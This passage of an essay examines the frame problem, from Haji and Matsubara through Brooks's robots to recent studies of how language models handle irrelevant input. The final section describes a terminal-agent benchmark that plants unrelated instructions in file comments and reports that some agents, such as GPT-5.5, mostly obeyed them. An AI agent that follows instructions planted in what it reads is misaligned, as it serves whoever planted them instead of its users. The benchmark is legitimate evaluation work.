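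He supports this with an experiment by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein. In Haji's account, five pairs of kittens lived in darkness until they could walk. Then, for three hours a day over ten days, one kitten in each pair moved freely in a lit apparatus while the other rode in a gondola that copied its partner's movements, so both had the same amount of visual experience but only the freely moving kitten controlled it.

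The experimenters then tested three basic visual behaviours. They lowered each kitten towards a table to see whether it stretched out its paws, placed it near an apparent drop under glass, and moved a hand suddenly towards its eyes. All the kittens that had moved freely reached for the table, avoided the drop and blinked, while none of the gondola kittens did any of these things.

The second piece of evidence concerns human eyes, which move constantly even when a person seems to be looking steadily at something. Researchers can use a mirror attached to a contact lens to make an image move with the eye, so that it stays still on the retina. Meaningful parts of the image, such as the nose or neck of a face, then vanish and reappear, although a still image should be ideal if seeing meant passively receiving a picture. Haji adds that six-year-olds move their gaze about four times as much as three-year-olds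 when they look at a figure, roughly tracing its outline. They are much better at picking out the same figure later.

Both findings are good evidence that perception is not passive, but they do not show that it works without representations. The kittens that moved freely may have learned how their own steps changed what they saw, and stored what they learned. The six-year-olds who recognized a figure must have retained something about it after it was gone. People may build representations by moving their eyes.

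The evidence does not remove the partiality of information either. The eye fixes on one point at a time, and a person has to act before looking everywhere. Nakayama, drawing on the philosopher John Pollock, notes that even the narrow frame problem arises in perception. People see only a fragment of the world at any moment, so they have to assume that a table they saw a few seconds ago is still there. They also have to know which properties are stable enough for that assumption.

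Haji admits that his answer is incomplete. If an explanation could always continue with another example, people must know when they have heard enough, and he cannot say how. He looks for a clue in the work of the linguist George Lakoff, who argues that human bodies shape human concepts. In one study that Lakoff discusses, speakers of Tzeltal, a language of southern Mexico, tended to name jungle plants by genus, such as "oak", although they also knew the names of species. Categories at this level are the easiest to perceive, learn and remember.

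If the body favours one level of detail, a person has fewer possibilities to consider. That would explain how people limit their search, but it would not show that they never needed to. Haji also notes that the favoured level varies with culture and expertise, so the body cannot be the whole explanation. He leaves open the question of where to stop, which is very close to Fodor's description of the frame problem. His argument makes a strong case against one picture of the human mind, but it does not support the conclusion that humans have no frame problem.

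### Robots without representations

Matsubara and Hasida had already replied to a position like Haji's. In March 1990 the magazine *Gendai Shisō* published a Japanese translation of *Intelligence without Representation*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Four months later it published their article 表象なしのロボットもフレーム問題に悩む ("Robots without Representations Also Suffer from the Frame Problem"). Haji mentions the article only in a footnote, where he says that a rebuttal would take another paper.

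Brooks's robots are a good test. Kureha Makoto, in *ロボットは反表象主義の夢を見るか？* ("Do Robots Dream of Anti-representationalism?"), contrasts them with Shakey, which needed six to eight hours to travel a few metres and complete a task. Shakey built a model of its surroundings, planned with it, then acted. Brooks removed the central model. One of his insect-like robots had a layer that avoided objects, a second that made it wander when there was nothing to avoid, and a third that could override the wandering to send it somewhere distant. Each layer responded directly to the world, so the robot was quick and coped well with change.

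A robot like this has no stored picture to keep up to date, so it avoids the difficulty about the teacup and the spoon. But it still responds only to the few features of its surroundings that its designer has chosen. If one of its layers made it pull wagons out of rooms, it would pull out the bomb too, as R1 did. Another layer could make it avoid bombs, but then someone would have to foresee the next danger. This may not be how Matsubara and Hasida argued, but it supports their conclusion.

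The centrifugal governor of a steam engine is a simpler example of the same thing. As the engine speeds up, two weighted arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine down. The philosopher Tim van Gelder argues that the arms and the engine continuously influence each other, and that talk of representation adds nothing to the explanation. He may well be right, but the governor needs no guide to relevance because its designer had already decided that only speed matters. It does not respond to anything else, such as a fire in the engine house.

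Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio object that such examples avoid "representation-hungry" tasks, such as reasoning about things that are absent or have not happened. Deciding whether to move the wagon is one of these, since the explosion has not happened yet. Kureha does not find the objection decisive. He cites a model of how people judge whether they could reach an object with a stick, which works without representations although the judgement concerns a future action. He says it is an empirical question how far such explanations extend, and he recommends using representations only where they are needed.

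That advice is more cautious than Haji's and easier to defend. Philosophers in a project that Mino Tadashi led from 1997 to 1999 were similarly wary of a quick dissolution. Mino reports in *A Cognitive Study of Linguistic Comprehension* that Todayama Kazuhisa critically examined the claim that Brooks's approach dissolves the frame problem, and that Hattori Hiroyuki did the same for neural networks. Another member, Kashiwabata, argued that the name covers a cluster of related problems that need sorting out. Brooks's robots support this view, because they avoid the problem of updating a model but can still miss what matters.

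### Later uses of the idea

The view that humans share the frame problem has since entered introductory material. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (人工知能学会, 2018) produced a handout for a student session at its 2018 conference that retells Dennett's story and then states that humans cannot completely solve the problem either, but often cope well. In its example, people moving a battery do not wonder whether the ceiling will fall, because they know from common sense that it won't. The handout cites Dennett but not Matsubara, although Matsubara had described humans in 1990 as often succeeding without a complete solution. It leaves open what common sense is and whether a neural network could acquire it from experience.

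Nishimura and Suwa (2020), in *Argument for Emerging Cognition to Overcome Frame Problem*, write instead that people overcome the problem in their daily lives. They draw on Nishimura's fieldwork along the Tamagawa River, where chance events led him to see new meanings in his surroundings and act in new ways. They call this "emerging cognition". One person's experience cannot show how often people succeed, and it gives little evidence of what Nishimura failed to notice. By Matsubara's standard, what Nishimura and Suwa call overcoming the problem would still be a quasi-solution.

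## What the argument implies for general AI

If people get by without completely solving the frame problem, perhaps machines can too. This matters most for artificial general intelligence, or general AI. Arakawa, Yamakawa and Ichise (2014), in *汎用人工知能の研究動向* ("Research Trends in Artificial General Intelligence"), use the term for AI meant to acquire many different skills, rather than AI for one particular task.

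### Two arguments about machines

A pessimist might argue as follows:

1. A machine has to solve the frame problem to be generally intelligent.
2. No machine can solve the frame problem.
3. So no machine can be generally intelligent.

Dreyfus came close to this in 1972. According to a book introduction on Keiso Biblio (2024), Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had predicted in 1958 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. By 1968 neither was close to happening. Dreyfus concluded that all intelligent behaviour involves human abilities that nobody can program, and that little further important progress was likely.

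Matsubara's thesis supports a different argument:

1. No human can completely solve the frame problem.
2. Humans are generally intelligent.
3. So an agent can be generally intelligent without completely solving the frame problem.

Matsubara agrees with the pessimist that no machine can completely solve the generalized frame problem, but his conclusion contradicts the pessimist's claim that general intelligence requires a solution. In his view, the lack of a complete solution doesn't settle whether a machine can be intelligent.

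The pessimist could reply that general intelligence only requires a quasi-solution, which means coping about as well as people do. This claim is much more plausible, but the pessimist would then have to show that no machine can cope that well. The pessimist can't show this by appealing to finite capacity, because people have finite capacity and do cope. The argument looks strong only if "solve" means coping well in one premise and never failing in the other.

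The argument doesn't show that anyone can build general AI. Like people, a thermostat can't solve the frame problem, but it isn't generally intelligent. Machines might also lack something else that people have, such as the responsiveness to meaning that Miracchi stresses. Matsubara's thesis also doesn't explain how people reach their quasi-solution, so engineers can't use it to reproduce that ability in machines.

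In his later talks, Matsubara does not treat the frame problem as a barrier to general AI. In a 2018 lecture that Fujitsu published, he said that people still did better at problems with unclear rules and no fixed limits, but that AI would gradually catch up with and overtake them in various fields. In another talk from around then, he listed the frame problem among AI's weaknesses as "(still)" unsolved. The word "still" does not fit well with his 1990 thesis, so he may have meant a quasi-solution. In *人工知能と認知科学* (2020) ("Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science"), he wrote that AI research should now aim to understand general intelligence by building it, and gave the frame problem as one example.

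He was more reserved in his 2025 lecture at the Ministry of Finance. He said that AI still fell short of human experts on many open-ended problems and that generative AI did not understand meaning at all. Its mistakes had become much rarer, he said, but could never disappear while it worked statistically. His 1990 thesis also rules out an agent that never fails, but because of limited capacity rather than statistical methods.

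### Haji's prediction

Haji avoids the argument from human failure by denying that humans have the frame problem. He predicted that the problem would remain a deadlock as long as researchers relied on representationalism, and that nobody would achieve AI until the deadlock was broken. Nakashima similarly links early AI's failure on the problem to its attempt to handle everything through internal representations.

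Unlike Dreyfus, Haji did not want to reject AI research. He thought that simulating the human body would be very difficult but possible. He also had some sympathy for parallel distributed processing, a neural-network approach of the 1980s, though he did not discuss it further.

Today's language models are closer to those networks than to the programs Haji criticized. They learn from large amounts of text, so nobody writes down the facts they use. They can also do long tasks. Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, tested ten AI agents on 89 tasks in a computer terminal, such as recovering databases and repairing damaged code repositories. The best agent, GPT-5.5, completed 73% of them.

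Whether this counts against Haji depends on whether such systems are representationalist, which is disputed. Their internal states do carry information about things in the world. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) traced how five small models complete sentences such as "The capital of Germany is". They found that the internal state at the subject's position favours words associated with that subject, and call such states representations.

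But these states are patterns of numbers produced by training, and no designer chose them as symbols. A terminal agent also acts before it has finished thinking. It runs a command, reads the result and then decides what to do next. Haji's definition requires both symbols and cognition before action, so these agents are a doubtful case at best.

If AI agents trained on text are representationalist, they cast doubt on Matsubara's prediction, because they do useful work without a complete list of relevant facts. If they aren't, nobody has tested the prediction on them, and his advice to abandon representationalism looks good. His emphasis on the body is harder to defend, since these agents often find the right file without a body. A defender could answer that they learned from text written by people who have bodies.

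### Fewer errors, but never none

An agent with more computing power can check more consequences before it acts, so it should overlook something important less often. In an open world it still can't check everything, so Matsubara's thesis suggests that such errors will not disappear.

An agent that fails less often per action may still make as many errors overall if it performs more actions. Suppose a hundred times as much computing power cuts the failure rate of the agent with the 99% ordering to 0.01%, but people then give it 10,000 actions instead of 100. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, the same as before.

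The unsolvability argument supports only the claim that errors never disappear. The claim that they become rarer as an agent gains power also depends on the agent using that power to check the right things. A more powerful machine that made just as many errors would be surprising, but it wouldn't refute Matsubara's argument.

A machine that never overlooked anything important in an open world would refute Matsubara, but no run of successes could establish that such a machine existed. If an agent completed 3,000 varied tasks without overlooking anything important, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. And no one could prove that its way of judging relevance was perfect without a complete list of what it might miss.

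The thesis is very hard to test by observation. It is more a claim about what perfection would require than a forecast. If a machine made errors so rarely that nobody cared, the thesis would become unimportant without being refuted. It is more useful to ask how often machines make such errors and what reduces them.

### A written version of the problem

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, turned the frame problem into a written exercise. The model plays a city guide and receives ten facts, including that a car has broken down on the street, a building could collapse at any moment, and mimosa is in bloom in a park. The model must decide which facts affect the route to the library and which it can ignore, then suggest a route. The prompt then introduces a closed path near the café and the visitor's wish to take a train to a museum afterwards.

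Oka gave this prompt, without worked examples, to 12 models, one of them in two versions, and ran each version five times. ChatGPT 4o graded the answers out of 60, ten points for each of six criteria, such as selecting relevant information and adapting to changes. ChatGPT 4o was also one of the models tested, though Oka replaced the models' names with numbers before grading.

| Model | Average score out of 60 |
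|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 53.6 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 47.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 |
| Phi 3 | 28.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 27.8 |
| Phi 3, compressed version | 19.0 |
| Six other small models | 0 to 10.0 |

Oka concludes that some models may be acquiring the abilities needed for meaningful and stable answers. This limited conclusion is fair, because nobody gave these models axioms about mimosa or broken-down cars, and the best of them still sorted the facts well, which Dennett's R1D1 could not do.

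But the prompt removes most of the difficulty. Oka had already reduced a city to ten facts, so a model only has to sort a short list. Asking which facts it can ignore is like asking for R2D1's list of irrelevant implications, which does no harm with ten entries but would with thousands. There is no map, so nobody can check the route, and the model never has to follow it and find out what it forgot. One prompt also can't show how often a model goes wrong elsewhere. Repeating the prompt sometimes adds little, since Phi 3 gave the same answer all five times.

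### What irrelevant material does

Several 2026 studies measure the effect of irrelevant material more directly. The researchers were testing reliability, not Matsubara's thesis, so applying the thesis to their results is an interpretation.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, gave eight language models up to 500 questions from each of four standard tests. Each model answered each question 20 times with 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of it and 20 times without them. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read.

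Average accuracy usually changed little, and for GPT-5.5 it moved by less than one percentage point on every test. But accuracy rose or fell sharply on some questions. On the worst-affected tenth of questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell by 12.2 points and Mistral Large 3's by 53.2, after a correction for chance variation.

More reasoning helped up to a point. On MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test, the worst-tenth drop for GPT-4.1 shrank from 19.7 to 6.4 points when it wrote out its reasoning. GPT-5.4 also improved with a little reasoning, but raising the effort from medium to high did not reduce its worst drops further. At high effort it made few calculation errors, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

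This only loosely fits what the thesis suggests. Matsubara's agents go wrong because they can consult only part of the information, whereas these models had the whole prompt available, and even ten tokens of nonsense affected their answers. They had trouble ignoring irrelevant text, which makes them more like R2D1. The nonsense also improved some answers. It may simply have changed the model's answer on questions where it was already unsure, since Zhang and colleagues found larger changes on such questions.

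Longer reasoning can also make things worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told models that they had, for example, an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits they had. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned briefly, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% when it reasoned at length. The models tended to return to the irrelevant details and try to use everything in the prompt. R1D1 made a similar mistake when it spent its time on the wagon's wheels.

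In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) also found that accuracy tended to fall with longer reasoning when prompts contained distractors. Random documents lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score by 9%, while misleading material written for each question lowered it by 38%. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better, but the results show that extra computation doesn't automatically reduce errors about what is relevant.

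Larger models are not better in every respect. In *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026), Kukreja, Sah and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two older families. In one family, the largest model was about four times as resistant to false statements as the smallest, but more than twice as likely to favour a random word it had just read.

Training models to ignore irrelevant information seems more promising. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that irrelevant documents lowered its model's scores by 30–40%, and that training on questions with irrelevant documents reduced the drop to 10%.

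Terminal agents are a better test of Matsubara's idea because they choose what to look at. Mavali and colleagues removed a necessary piece of information from each task's instructions and put it somewhere the agent would probably come across, such as a comment in a file. They placed an unrelated instruction next to this cue, such as one to create a marker file. Agents came across the cue in 78–90% of runs, depending on the agent. In the rest, the agent worked without information it needed, which is partiality of information in Matsubara's sense.

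The table shows what four of the ten agents did. The figures for cues and distractors include only runs where the agent had seen them, and the combined score is the product of the two figures.

| Agent | Original tasks completed | Cue used successfully | Distractor ignored | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 85% | 27% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 77% | 94% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 75% | 12% | 9% |
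| Qwen-3.6 35B | 31% | 72% | 52% | 37% |

Being good at a task evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore distractors. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were almost equally good at the original tasks, but Claude Opus 4.7 ignored distractors more than three times as often. Qwen-3.6 35B completed less than half as many tasks as GPT-5.5 but had a higher combined score.

However, an agent can follow a distractor without misjudging its relevance. The distractors didn't interfere with the tasks, and agents often followed them and used the cue as well. GPT-5.5 may have recognized an instruction as unrelated and obeyed it anyway, which would be a mistake about whom to obey. Claude Opus 4.7 followed only 6% of the distractors it saw, and the experiment gives no reason to think a better finite agent couldn't have ignored those too.
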